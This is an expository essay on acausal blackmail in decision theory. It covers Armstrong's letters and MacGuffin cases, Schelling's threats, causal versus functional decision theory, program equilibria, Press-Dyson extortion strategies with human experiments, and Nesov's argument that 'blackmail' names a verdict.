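# Acausal blackmail in decision theory: whether "blackmail" is a real category or only a label

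## Threats, offers and agents that predict each other

Acausal blackmail is a problem in decision theory about threats among agents that can predict one another. The threatener decides whether to threaten by forecasting how the target will respond, sometimes without the two ever communicating. The usual advice to the target is to refuse blackmail and accept trade, but there is no agreed way to tell them apart.

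Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In the first, two people have had an affair, and one of them holds letters that prove it. Publishing the letters would hurt both, but the holder commits to doing so unless the other pays, which is textbook blackmail. In the second, someone owns an object, which Armstrong calls a "MacGuffin". It is worth £9 to its owner, who commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less.

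Armstrong listed the features that make the letters case look like blackmail and found that the MacGuffin case has them too. Someone commits to doing X unless the other party does Y. Doing X is against that person's own interest, and they wouldn't do it if there were no chance of getting Y. The other party would prefer that there were no such commitment. Turning down £9.50 for a thing worth £9 is a loss, just as publishing one's own love letters is. But sellers normally hold out for a price. If the owner had paid £500 for the item and the buyer valued it at £1,000, the owner's behaviour would seem perfectly reasonable, though the formal structure would be the same.

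With suitable numbers, the two cases match exactly. Suppose publishing the letters would cost their holder the equivalent of £10 and the target £90, and the holder demands £40. Suppose also that the MacGuffin is worth £10 to its owner and £110 to a collector, and the owner demands £60.

| Outcome | Letters (holder, target) | MacGuffin (owner, collector) |
|---|---|---|
| The other party pays | +40, −40 | +50, +50 |
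| The other party refuses and the commitment holds | −10, −90 | 0, 0 |
| The commitment gives way (silence for nothing; a sale at £20) | 0, 0 | +10, +90 |

Adding a fixed amount to all of one agent's payoffs never changes which option that agent prefers. Adding 10 to each of the holder's payoffs and 90 to each of the target's turns the letters column into the MacGuffin column. An agent that decides from these payoffs alone will therefore treat the two cases alike, even though only the letters column has negative payoffs.

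The table doesn't show which row describes the world where nobody approached anybody. For the letters, it is the bottom row, with no demand, no payment and no scandal. For the MacGuffin, it is the middle row, with no sale. This reference outcome is called the *default*. Compared with the default, the target of the letters can only lose, while the collector can only gain. That distinguishes the two cases, but people disagree about defaults, and Armstrong had hoped for a distinction that would work without one.

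The harshness of the demand doesn't separate blackmail from trade either. In the comments, Armstrong imagined someone who will return the letters in exchange for an evening's conversation, which is a mild demand but still backed by a threat. He also imagined someone selling a MacGuffin that can save a civilisation, at a price of 99.9 per cent of everything that civilisation is worth. That price is extreme, but the proposal still appears to be an offer of sale.

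The commenter Richard Kennaway asked why this was more than a decision about how to use a word. Armstrong replied that he wanted decision theories that resist blackmail and can still negotiate. An agent that refuses every demand of this form keeps its £40, but whenever a seller holds firm it goes without the MacGuffin and forgoes a gain of £50. An agent that pays whenever paying beats the alternative gets the MacGuffin, but it also pays for the letters, and each such payment gives others a reason to look for letters.

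### Threats, promises and commitments

Much of the vocabulary is older than the forum posts. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, the economist Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a claim that one will respond to another party's action in a way one would plainly prefer not to when the time came. This distinguishes threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway. She is making a threat if she says she will shoot but would rather not.

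A threat therefore needs a commitment behind it. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it might face, and a *commitment* is a policy the agent will follow even when doing something else would be better for it at the time. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow up himself and another person unless the other person closes the window, which nobody will believe unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

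In simple cases, a *promise* is a commitment that the other party welcomes. Schelling observed that the person making the commitment gives something up when a promise succeeds or when a threat fails. Someone who promises £100 for a favour must pay once the favour is done. Someone whose threat succeeds gives up nothing, so a larger threat than necessary is usually just superfluous. For example, a man who wants the last slice of toast can threaten to throw his scrambled eggs at your new suit or to blow his brains out over it. He gets the toast either way, provided you know he has arranged to have to carry out the threat.

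Everything then hangs on how often threats fail, and Schelling worked this out in a small model. The threatener gains 1 if the target yields, gets 0 if the target refuses and nothing happens, and loses Y by carrying out the threat. Let P be the chance that the threat fails, for whatever reason. A threatener who always carries through expects

(1 − P) − PY,

which beats making no threat only while P is below 1/(1 + Y). With Y at 9, one failure in ten wipes out the profit. This is a large part of the appeal of refusing: a threatener who expects refusal has little reason to begin.

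The same model also supplies a way round refusal. The threatener can commit to only a *chance* π of carrying out the threat. Compared with yielding, the target gains 1 by defying a threat that comes to nothing and loses X if the threatener carries it out, so yielding is still the better choice as long as π exceeds 1/(1 + X). With X also at 9, a chance just above one in ten is enough, and now the threat is profitable even if it fails half the time. How much refusal it takes to deter a threatener depends, then, on how finely the threatener can scale the threat down. (The model takes P to be independent of π, which Schelling called a somewhat special assumption. A smaller threat may well fail more often.)

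The difference between threats and promises doesn't cleanly separate blackmail from trade. Schelling conceded that the exact line between the two "is not obvious", and gave a game in which neither works alone. One player wants the other to choose option II, but the other would normally choose option I and get 5. A threat to punish option I isn't enough, because the punishing move would leave the other player with 1 under option I and 0 under option II. If the first player also promises to be lenient after option II, the other player chooses it and gets 4. Governments that want spies to give themselves up face the same problem, because relentless pursuit won't persuade them without an offer of immunity.

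Schelling concluded that "threat" and "promise" are best understood as names for different aspects of one tactic, in which an agent selectively binds its own future responses. Both of Armstrong's cases support this. The threat to publish the letters is useless without an implied promise to keep quiet after payment. The MacGuffin's owner promises to hand it over for £60, and so also threatens to keep it if offered £59.

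Lawyers usually reserve the word "blackmail" for threats to reveal something. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes the standard case, in which a celebrity must pay to keep an embarrassing secret quiet. The legal puzzle is why this should be a crime when people may lawfully sell information. The wider practice of backing demands with threats of harm is called extortion. Decision theorists in this literature use "blackmail" for all of it, including ransom and bomb threats, and they ask how the target should respond.

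### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

The literature on acausal blackmail starts from agents that can predict each other much better than the threatener discussed so far, who had to guess. Its simplest model is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

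Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) used this version to introduce their theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. A player who considers only the effects of her act will defect, since her act can't affect her twin's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should cooperate. Her twin will reach the same decision she does, so she only needs to compare the outcome where both cooperate with the one where both defect.

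Influence of this kind is *acausal* because it depends on one agent's prediction of another, or on similar reasoning, with no signal or physical effect between them and nothing travelling backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum.

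The theories disagree about what to choose in Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the chooser to take it alone, or left it empty if she expected the chooser to take both.

Under *causal decision theory*, one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The act can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance that the money is there. Under *functional decision theory*, one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The prediction then varies with the choice, so taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value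 of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The causal theorist picks the act *a* that maximises E[V | do(*a*)], and the functional theorist picks the one that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)]. V is the payoff, P is the agent's beliefs, and G is the agent's picture of what depends on what. The "do" means to imagine setting something and then update only what depends on it. The causal theorist sets the physical act, while the functional theorist sets the output of the procedure, which the predictor's forecast depends on.

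Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, and Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for the choice, however the chooser arrives at it, and that anyone can make that choice. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal defends the causal side. He describes versions of the problem that someone could stage, with a predictor who does moderately well from statistical patterns, and argues that taking both boxes is sensible in those versions.

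Neal makes one exception, for nearly perfect prediction, which he argues would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the chooser could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so causal decision theory would itself recommend taking only one box. If he is right, a causal decision theorist may also have some reason to refuse threats, but only from threateners who simulate their targets.

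Causal and functional decision theory recommend different responses to the letters. Once the demand has arrived and the holder can no longer back out, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing 40 is better than losing 90. A holder who predicts this will make the demand. A functional decision theorist considers what follows if her decision procedure outputs *refuse*. A holder who predicts this refusal expects to lose 10 and gain nothing, so he does not make the demand and the target loses nothing. This kind of reasoning is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents following their theory "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas".

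The same calculation applies to the MacGuffin. If a collector's procedure refuses to pay £60, and the owner predicts the refusal and would rather sell for £20 than not sell, the collector ends up £90 ahead instead of £50. An owner can reason in the same way and refuse ever to lower the price. If both do this, there is no sale. As it stands, the argument for refusing blackmail also supports ruthless bargaining by buyers and sellers, so it needs a further criterion to identify when refusing is wise.

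There are four proposed accounts of what makes a demand blackmail. Vladimir Nesov denies that blackmail is a feature of the decision problem, and suggests that people call a demand blackmail once they have already judged that they should not cooperate. Others call a proposal blackmail when it leaves the target worse off than a default outcome, whether the target yields or refuses. The *refusal test* counts a demand as blackmail if the target would do better by being known in advance to refuse it. The fourth account treats both of Armstrong's cases as divisions of a shared gain, and defines the blackmailer as the one who demands an unfair share.

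These accounts disagree on three questions. The first is when yielding to a threat makes the target worse off. The second is whether a threatener can commit as firmly as a target can refuse. On this point, DiGiovanni says in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that common arguments that smart agents will avoid conflict are overconfident, though he expects such agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. The third is what remains of the distinction between a threat and an offer when the parties never communicate.

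## A prisoner's dilemma with an honest bargainer, a hard bargainer and a blackmailer

The four accounts are easier to compare using one small game in which the same player can trade, drive a hard bargain or blackmail. Armstrong devised most of this game in 2010. Its two characters, Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude, have had an affair. Armstrong credited the method to Yudkowsky, who had suggested it at a workshop of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

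*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a Countess who can pay a Baron to keep quiet about an affair. If he reveals it, they each lose 100. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 10. She can only pay or not pay, while he chooses among four policies: always keep quiet, always reveal, reveal only if she pays, and reveal only if she doesn't.

For each policy, he supposes that he has adopted it and that she knows this, then works out her best reply and his resulting payoff. She pays only if his policy is to reveal the affair unless she pays, since paying gains her nothing under the other three. That policy brings him 10 and the others bring him 0 or −100, so he blackmails her and she pays.

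The Baron's own loss from a scandal doesn't affect this reasoning. Armstrong pointed out that the Baron could also threaten to sell his children into slavery, burn his palace and boil himself in tar, and it would make no difference as long as he could commit to it. As with the slice of toast in Schelling's example, the threatener loses nothing by making a threat that always works, however excessive it is.

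The method also requires the players to be unequal. The Baron chooses a policy that sets his response to each thing the Countess might do, while she chooses a single act. She treats his policy as something she can't influence, and he knows this. Armstrong imagined them exchanging source code and sketched the two programs. The Baron's program runs the Countess's once for each policy he might adopt and keeps the most profitable policy. The Countess's program finds out which policy he has chosen and picks her best response.

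Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the chooser. Two agents can't have it over each other, since each would have to take the other's policy as fixed while the other was still trying out alternatives. But a third party could have it over the Baron. If the Countess's brother commits to shooting the Baron if he blackmails her, the Baron will calculate that he should keep quiet.

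Commenters asked what would stop the Countess from committing first to never paying. Nothing would, but the Countess in the model has made no such commitment, and the model doesn't show that every rational target must be like her.

### Three policies for the Baron

Armstrong then had the couple play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with the Baron keeping his advantage. The Baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

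| | Countess cooperates | Countess defects |
|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Baron defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Baron again has four simple policies. If he always cooperates, she defects and he gets 0. If he always defects, she defects too and he gets 1. If he does the opposite of whatever she does, she defects and gets 5, while he gets 0. If he copies her move, she gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she cooperates and both get 3. Copying is the best of the four policies for him, and it makes him an *honest bargainer*.

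He can do better if he may also randomise. Suppose he always defects if she defects, but tosses a fair coin if she cooperates and cooperates only on heads. She averages 1.5 by cooperating, since she gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, and gets 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. He averages 4. This is a *hard bargain*, because he takes much more than she does but leaves her better off than if they had both defected.

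The coin needn't be fair. If he cooperates with probability *q* when she does, she expects 3*q* and he expects 5 − 2*q*. She accepts this as long as 3*q* is more than 1, so he can lower *q* almost to one third. He then gets nearly 13/3, or about 4.33, and she gets barely more than 1. His gain is smaller than her loss, so their combined payoff falls from 6 when both cooperate to 5.5 with the fair coin and about 5.33 at the limit.

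He can't get the full 5 this way, because he would have to defect every time she cooperated, leaving her with 0. The worst he can threaten if she defects is to defect too, which would give her 1. She prefers 1 to 0, so the demand fails.

In Armstrong's next version, a butler leaves a pair of nuclear bombs by the bed. Each player can now set one off, which gives both players a payoff of minus infinity. Replacing that payoff with −100 lets us calculate with small chances of disaster. The Baron's policy is to defect if the other player cooperates and to set off his bomb if she does anything else. She gets 0 if she cooperates and −100 if she doesn't, so she cooperates, he gets 5, and neither player uses a bomb.

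| Baron's policy | If she cooperates (Baron, Countess) | If she defects (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bargainer: copy her move | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Hard bargainer: toss a coin if she cooperates, defect if she defects | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| Blackmailer: defect if she cooperates, use the device if she defects | 5, 0 | −100, −100 |

Each time, the Baron picks the policy that gets him the most, given the Countess's reply. Only the list of policies available to him changes. He is honest when copying is the best he can do, and he turns to blackmail once he has a bad enough threat. The Countess doesn't change either. She also has a device, but it doesn't help her because she can't make its use depend on which policy he adopts.

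Suppose that if she defects, the Baron uses the device only with some probability and otherwise just defects. Schelling's threshold, 1/(1 + X), applies with X equal to 100, so she yields as long as that probability is above 1/101, which means a 1 per cent chance is enough. If the losses were infinite instead of 100, any chance above zero would be enough, and the example could not show how large a threat the Baron needs.

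Armstrong later named a similar pair of tactics in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. In "extortion", someone threatens to hurt the other party unless it makes a concession. In "brinksmanship", someone threatens to wreck the deal between them unless the other party makes a better offer. He wrote that the two sound very alike but differ in their default point. If the default here is that both defect, the hard bargainer only threatens to return the Countess to it, while the blackmailer threatens to put her 101 below it. Yielding to the hard bargainer gives her 1.5, which is better than the default, and yielding to the blackmailer gives her 0, which is worse. Someone who took mutual cooperation as the default would say that the hard bargainer harms her too. The proposed tests for blackmail, including tests of refusal and of fairness, have to sort all three policies, and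 they are most likely to disagree about the hard bargainer.

The blackmailer's success also depends on the Countess yielding. If she defects regardless, he must either lose 100 or break his commitment. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a post about a version of this game from Yudkowsky, replies that a threatener with many victims might accept the loss, because destroying an occasional opponent who doesn't respond to threats would keep the others convinced that they should surrender.

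### What programs that read each other can sustain

These examples depend heavily on the Baron's advantage. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a more even contest. Each player gives a computer a program that will choose a move, and each program can read the text of the other. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the first player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Comparing texts also avoids the regress that worried Armstrong, where each agent simulates the other simulating it, because the comparison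 always ends.

Tennenholtz then proved a much more general result. For each player, find the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, assuming the player makes the best possible reply. For the Countess this guaranteed minimum is

*v* = min over the Baron's strategies of (max over her moves of her payoff).

If the Baron cooperates with probability *q*, her best reply is to defect, which gives her 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. The lowest he can make this is 1, by always defecting. By symmetry, the lowest payoff she can hold him to is also 1.

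The theorem states that any feasible payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least this minimum. "Feasible" means that some combination of moves, possibly random, would produce them. The proof generalises the program above. Every player submits the same text, which contains the intended move for each player and also the harshest punishment for each possible deviator. If the texts all match, everyone plays the intended move. If one player's text is different, the others punish that player. (The theorem covers players who randomise independently. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues extended it to correlated play, but in the Baron and Countess's game this adds no new payoffs.)

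Without the device, both the honest and the hard bargain are equilibria. For the hard bargain, if the submitted texts match, the shared program has the Baron toss his coin and the Countess cooperate; otherwise, both defect. She can't gain by submitting something else, because she would get at most 1 instead of 1.5. The split of 5 and 0 can't be an equilibrium, since 0 is below her minimum.

The device lowers each player's minimum from 1 to −100, because either player can use it to hold the other to −100 whatever the other does. Every feasible outcome now gives both players at least their minimum, including the one where the Baron gets 5 and the Countess gets 0. A program that supports blackmail has the Baron defect and the Countess cooperate when the two programs' texts match, and sets off the device otherwise. If both submit this program, the Countess would get −100 instead of 0 by changing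 hers.

By the same theorem, payoffs of 3 each are also an equilibrium, as are 0 for the Baron and 5 for the Countess. The device makes blackmail possible but doesn't make it the likely result. In Armstrong's version, the Baron chooses a policy and the Countess adapts to it, and this advantage determines the outcome. In Tennenholtz's version, neither player has such an advantage, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the Countess to submit a program that lets the Baron exploit her.

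The Baron and the Countess may also fail to submit matching programs. Suppose the Baron uses his program to demand 5, the Countess uses hers to demand 3 each, and both use the device to punish a mismatch. Each then loses 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, raises this danger about conditional commitments in general. Such commitments can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

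Even if both players want the same outcome, one extra space in a program could make it fail Tennenholtz's comparison and bring on the punishment, although the program behaves identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle" for this kind of reason. They study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. Brittleness is a serious defect when each side loses 100 from the punishment, rather than the difference between 3 and 1.

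### "Extortion" over many rounds

Real bargainers often can't read each other's programs, but they can watch each other's behavior over many encounters. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that let one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tie the other's average score to her own. They called one family of these strategies extortionate, a term still in use. Despite the name, these strategies are closer to the Baron with his coin than to the Baron with his bomb.

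An extortionate strategy looks back only one round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way the previous round could have gone. Press and Dyson showed that a suitable choice of these four numbers enforces, over the long run,

*s*₁ − 1 = χ(*s*₂ − 1),

where *s*₁ is the extorter's average score, *s*₂ is the partner's, and 1 is the payoff when both defect. The number χ is the extortion factor. If it is 3, the extorter's surplus over mutual defection is always three times the partner's.

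Press and Dyson proved this by writing any weighted combination of the two average scores as a fraction with a determinant on top. A determinant is a number computed from a square table, and it is zero whenever two of the table's columns are equal. One column in this table depends only on the extorter's four probabilities, and another holds the chosen combination of payoffs. The extorter sets her probabilities so that these two columns match, which makes the determinant, and therefore the combination of scores, zero whatever the partner does. A partner who remembers more than one round gains no advantage from the longer memory.

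For a factor of 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated, 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected, and 0 after both defected. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds in the long run. The partner then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round, and the extorter about 3.73.

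The partner can't do better than 1.91 against this fixed strategy. That is still well above the 1 that each would get if both always defected, so what Press and Dyson call extortion is a hard bargain. The Baron's fair coin corresponds exactly to a factor of 6, since it gives him 4 and the Countess 1.5, which are surpluses of 3 and 0.5. As the factor rises without limit, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3 and the partner's falls towards 1. The Baron met the same limits when he made his coin as unfair as he dared. Press and Dyson explain that the extorter's score is limited because the extorter must leave the partner some reason to cooperate, and the same explanation applies to the Baron.

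Repetition by itself doesn't make the Baron's blackmail possible. A player who defects in every round gets at least 1 each time, so no strategy can push her average below 1. Press and Dyson found another kind of strategy that fixes the partner's score regardless of how the partner plays, but only at a value from 1 to 3. Lowering the minimum requires something like the device, which adds a worse outcome to each round.

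How well extortion works depends on what the partner understands. Press and Dyson first considered a partner who gradually adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score. In their simulations with a factor of 5, such partners always ended up cooperating fully, which gave them 1.59 and the extorter 3.94. A partner who realises that the extorter might change her strategy can instead defect for a while in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. With a factor of 3, defecting lowers the extorter's score by up to 2.73 a round and the partner's by up to 0.91. But if she has fixed her strategy and will not revise it, his resistance gains him nothing.

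### How people respond to hard bargains

Later theorists described a friendlier family, the *generous* strategies. These also tie the two scores together, but they measure from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. With the payoffs above, a strongly generous player makes sure that

3 − *s*₁ = 3(3 − *s*₂).

If the pair fall short of 3 each, the generous player's shortfall is three times the partner's. If the partner always cooperates, both get 3. The generous strategy differs from extortion only in the reference point and in which player does worse, so either a hard bargainer or a lenient one can use the same method.

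Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested both families on people. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which are the Baron and Countess's payoffs at 10 cents a point. The strong programs used a factor of 3 and the mild ones a factor of 1.5. The last column of the table follows from the theory of long games.

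| Program | Students | Program's average per round | Program's average if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

The extortionate programs beat their human partners, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones when the strong and mild versions were pooled. The strong extorter earned barely half of what it would have earned with a fully cooperative partner. Students facing strong extortion also earned less, about 13 cents a round compared with about 28 for those facing strong generosity, not counting the €10 each received for turning up.

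The students earned less against extortionate programs partly because they cooperated less, in 34.2 per cent of rounds compared with 67.7 per cent with generous programs. The gap widened as the game went on, and in the last ten rounds students cooperated 76.0 per cent of the time with generous programs and 39.7 per cent with extortionate ones. By then, a third of the students facing extortionate programs had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

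Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment the students were willing to pay for. Against strong extortion, when a student cooperated 10 per cent less, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concerns about equality had affected their decisions. On this reading, people resist a hard bargain even when it leaves them better off than no deal, which is some evidence that they care about more than the default.

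A simpler explanation is that the students had too little time to discover that cooperating would benefit them. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. But the programs weren't equally easy to learn from. The extortionate ones opened by defecting and never cooperated after both players had defected, so a student who kept defecting would see only defection. The strongly generous program opened by cooperating, and cooperated again after 36 per cent of the rounds in which both players had defected, so a student could learn, without taking any risk, that it would cooperate.

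The length of the game and what players know about their opponent do seem to matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used longer games in which people knew they were facing a computer, and found the opposite result: extortion earned more than generosity. This fits Press and Dyson's remark about lunch, since people have little reason to punish an opponent that can't learn.

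When people play each other, either side may try to extort, and either may give up trying. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, the attempts made cooperation collapse. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports an experiment in which players who behaved extortionately earned less than generous ones until the experimenters paid them a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response, at a cost to themselves, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative.

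Unequal power can make extortion profitable without such a bonus. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), 13 of the 29 players in the stronger role behaved extortionately. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of the other 16.

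## The view that "blackmail" names a verdict and not a kind of problem

In the game between the Baron and the Countess, the reader can see every outcome at once, so it is easy to say which policy is the blackmailer's. A real target has to decide after the demand has arrived. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), a LessWrong post, Nesov argued that by then nothing in the target's options marks them as blackmail. He asked whether blackmail is a basic concept of decision theory or only an emotional category, like rudeness or offence, which protects people by making them disapprove of certain decisions.

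Nesov began by comparing blackmail and bargaining with the default, which people ordinarily think of as doing nothing. In blackmail, someone else's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. In bargaining, the default is worse for you than what the other party is offering.

But the default is no longer available once someone has made the demand. Nesov joked that without it, a bomber who leaves your car alone seems to be giving you a charitable gift. Suppose a car is worth £1,000 to its owner. In one case, a bomber will blow it up unless she pays him £100. In the other, the car has a fault that will destroy it tonight, and the only mechanic who can fix it charges £100.

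| Outcome for the owner | Bomber | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −100 | −100 |
| She refuses | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| The other party never turned up | 0 | −1,000 |

When the bomber or the mechanic is standing in front of her, the owner knows that the case in the bottom row didn't happen. Without that row, the two columns are identical. An agent that looks only at the remaining rows has to treat both visitors alike, so it either pays every bomber or turns away every mechanic.

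The rule "don't respond to blackmail" therefore helps only after someone has decided which cases are blackmail, like the bomber's, and which are not, like the mechanic's. Nesov objects that this is the hardest part of the problem. He hypothesizes that people do it by intuition. The mind solves a difficult problem by methods they can't inspect and arrives at a suggestion not to cooperate, which he suggests they experience as the feeling that they are being blackmailed.

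A verdict can still be correct or incorrect. A chess player who calls a position lost may be correct, even though that judgment sums up a calculation about what follows and isn't visible on the board the way a missing rook is. Nesov denied only that blackmail is a *simple* property of the decision problem, so it could still be a complicated one.

In a comment on the post, Will Sawin went further and concluded that blackmail is a category people create, with no fundamental relevance to decision theory. He called an action "sacrificial" if it lowers the agent's own payoff while everyone else's actions stay the same. A policy of making such sacrifices is worthwhile if it changes other people's behaviour enough to outweigh the losses, either because they have seen the policy in use or because they can predict it. Whether to resist a threat then depends on the gains and losses, whatever the threat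 is called. Sawin pointed out that some countries paid off Somali pirates while the United States fought them, and thought he might give in to terrorism but not to blackmail.

Nesov rejected the first step. If other agents predict you, you can't vary your own action while holding theirs fixed, so "sacrificial" has no clear meaning. Refusing the bomber costs the owner £900 if he comes whatever she does, but it may cost her nothing if he comes only to people who would pay.

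### How people use the word

If people call something blackmail because they have already decided against it, their use of the word should depend on whom they side with as well as on the payoffs. Several comments on Nesov's post contain examples of this. When firefighters strike, the city and the union accuse each other of endangering people, and each may feel blackmailed by the other.

The law is another example. The state threatens to imprison people who break the law, which would leave them worse off than if it ignored them and would cost the state money. One commenter worried that an agent who refused all blackmail would have to ignore the law. His own rule was to refuse blackmail except from certain organisations, but he found this ugly and couldn't say which organisations to exempt. On Nesov's view, most people don't call the law blackmail because they have already concluded that they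 should obey it.

People can also feel something close to the anger of a blackmail victim even when nobody has threatened them. A commenter recalled that nineteenth-century railway companies made third-class benches deliberately uncomfortable so that passengers would pay for second class. A passenger on a hard bench may still be better off than with no train.

These examples support the claim that people apply the word by feel. They are much weaker evidence that no real distinction exists, since people can be careless with a word that has a good definition. If people do identify blackmail by feel, a threatener can exploit that. Another commenter imagined an extortionist who claims to have discovered someone else's plan to hurt the target and offers to prevent it for a fee that just covers his costs. A target who refuses blackmail but pays for help might hand over the money. Most people would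 be suspicious of that story, but the commenter expected threateners to become subtler in response.

### The threatener's earlier choice

An obvious reply to Nesov is that he started the game too late. One commenter compared his argument to describing a game and then, at the start of the second turn, telling everyone to ignore what the other player did on the first. The bomber chose to make a demand when he could have stayed at home. If the problem includes that choice, the table has its bottom row again and the two columns differ.

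This reply is right about the description. But payoffs alone still don't reveal blackmail, since the payoffs in the letters and MacGuffin cases match in all three outcomes. A list of payoffs doesn't show which outcome follows if nobody makes an approach, because that depends on the order of moves.

Nesov answered this line of thought in an exchange with another commenter, Kingreaper, who had also said that the blackmailer could have done otherwise. For an agent that has already observed the demand, the world without a demand is counterfactual, and so is the world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives the blackmailer $1,000. Nobody thinks the Monster world should affect the decision, so Nesov asked what formally distinguishes the two. Kingreaper replied that a commitment to refuse could have prevented the blackmail, whereas no commitment could have brought the Monster into existence.

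Someone else objected that a blackmailer can always back down. He might, for example, learn that the target has a record of refusing and take his bomb to someone more likely to give in. Nesov told the objector to assume that this can't happen. In that case, the demand has been made, no further negotiation is possible, and the agent must still decide whether the missing world matters.

Nesov pressed the same question in 2013, in the comments on Armstrong's post. Richard Kennaway had argued that the reference point is how things stood before the negotiation, and that everyone involved knows what that was. Nesov asked him to imagine that a landslide was already heading for his uninsured country house before the negotiation began. Things will get worse whatever anybody says, and measuring from the earlier state doesn't make the landslide a blackmailer. Nesov wanted to know how an opponent's decision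 procedure differs from the landslide.

### Choosing a policy before the demand arrives

An owner who evaluates whole policies asks which rule for dealing with bombers has the best results overall, rather than what to do now that the bomber is here. She judges the rules from a point at which a world without a demand is still possible, and the probability of that world depends on the rule she picks.

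Let *r* be the chance that the bomber turns up if her policy is to refuse, and *y* the chance if her policy is to pay. Refusing then costs her £1,000*r* on average and paying costs £100*y*, so she should refuse if *r* is less than a tenth of *y*. If the bomber always visits people who would pay, and mistakenly visits one in twenty of those who would refuse, refusing costs her £50 on average and paying costs £100.

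But she should pay the mechanic. If she would refuse, she loses the car whether he turns up or not. If she would pay, she saves £900 whenever he comes, so paying is better if there is any chance he will come. A landslide is equally likely whatever her policy is, so she should pay for protection from it if the price is low enough. In each case her final choice is between losing £100 and losing £1,000, and the answers differ only because of how the other branches depend on her policy.

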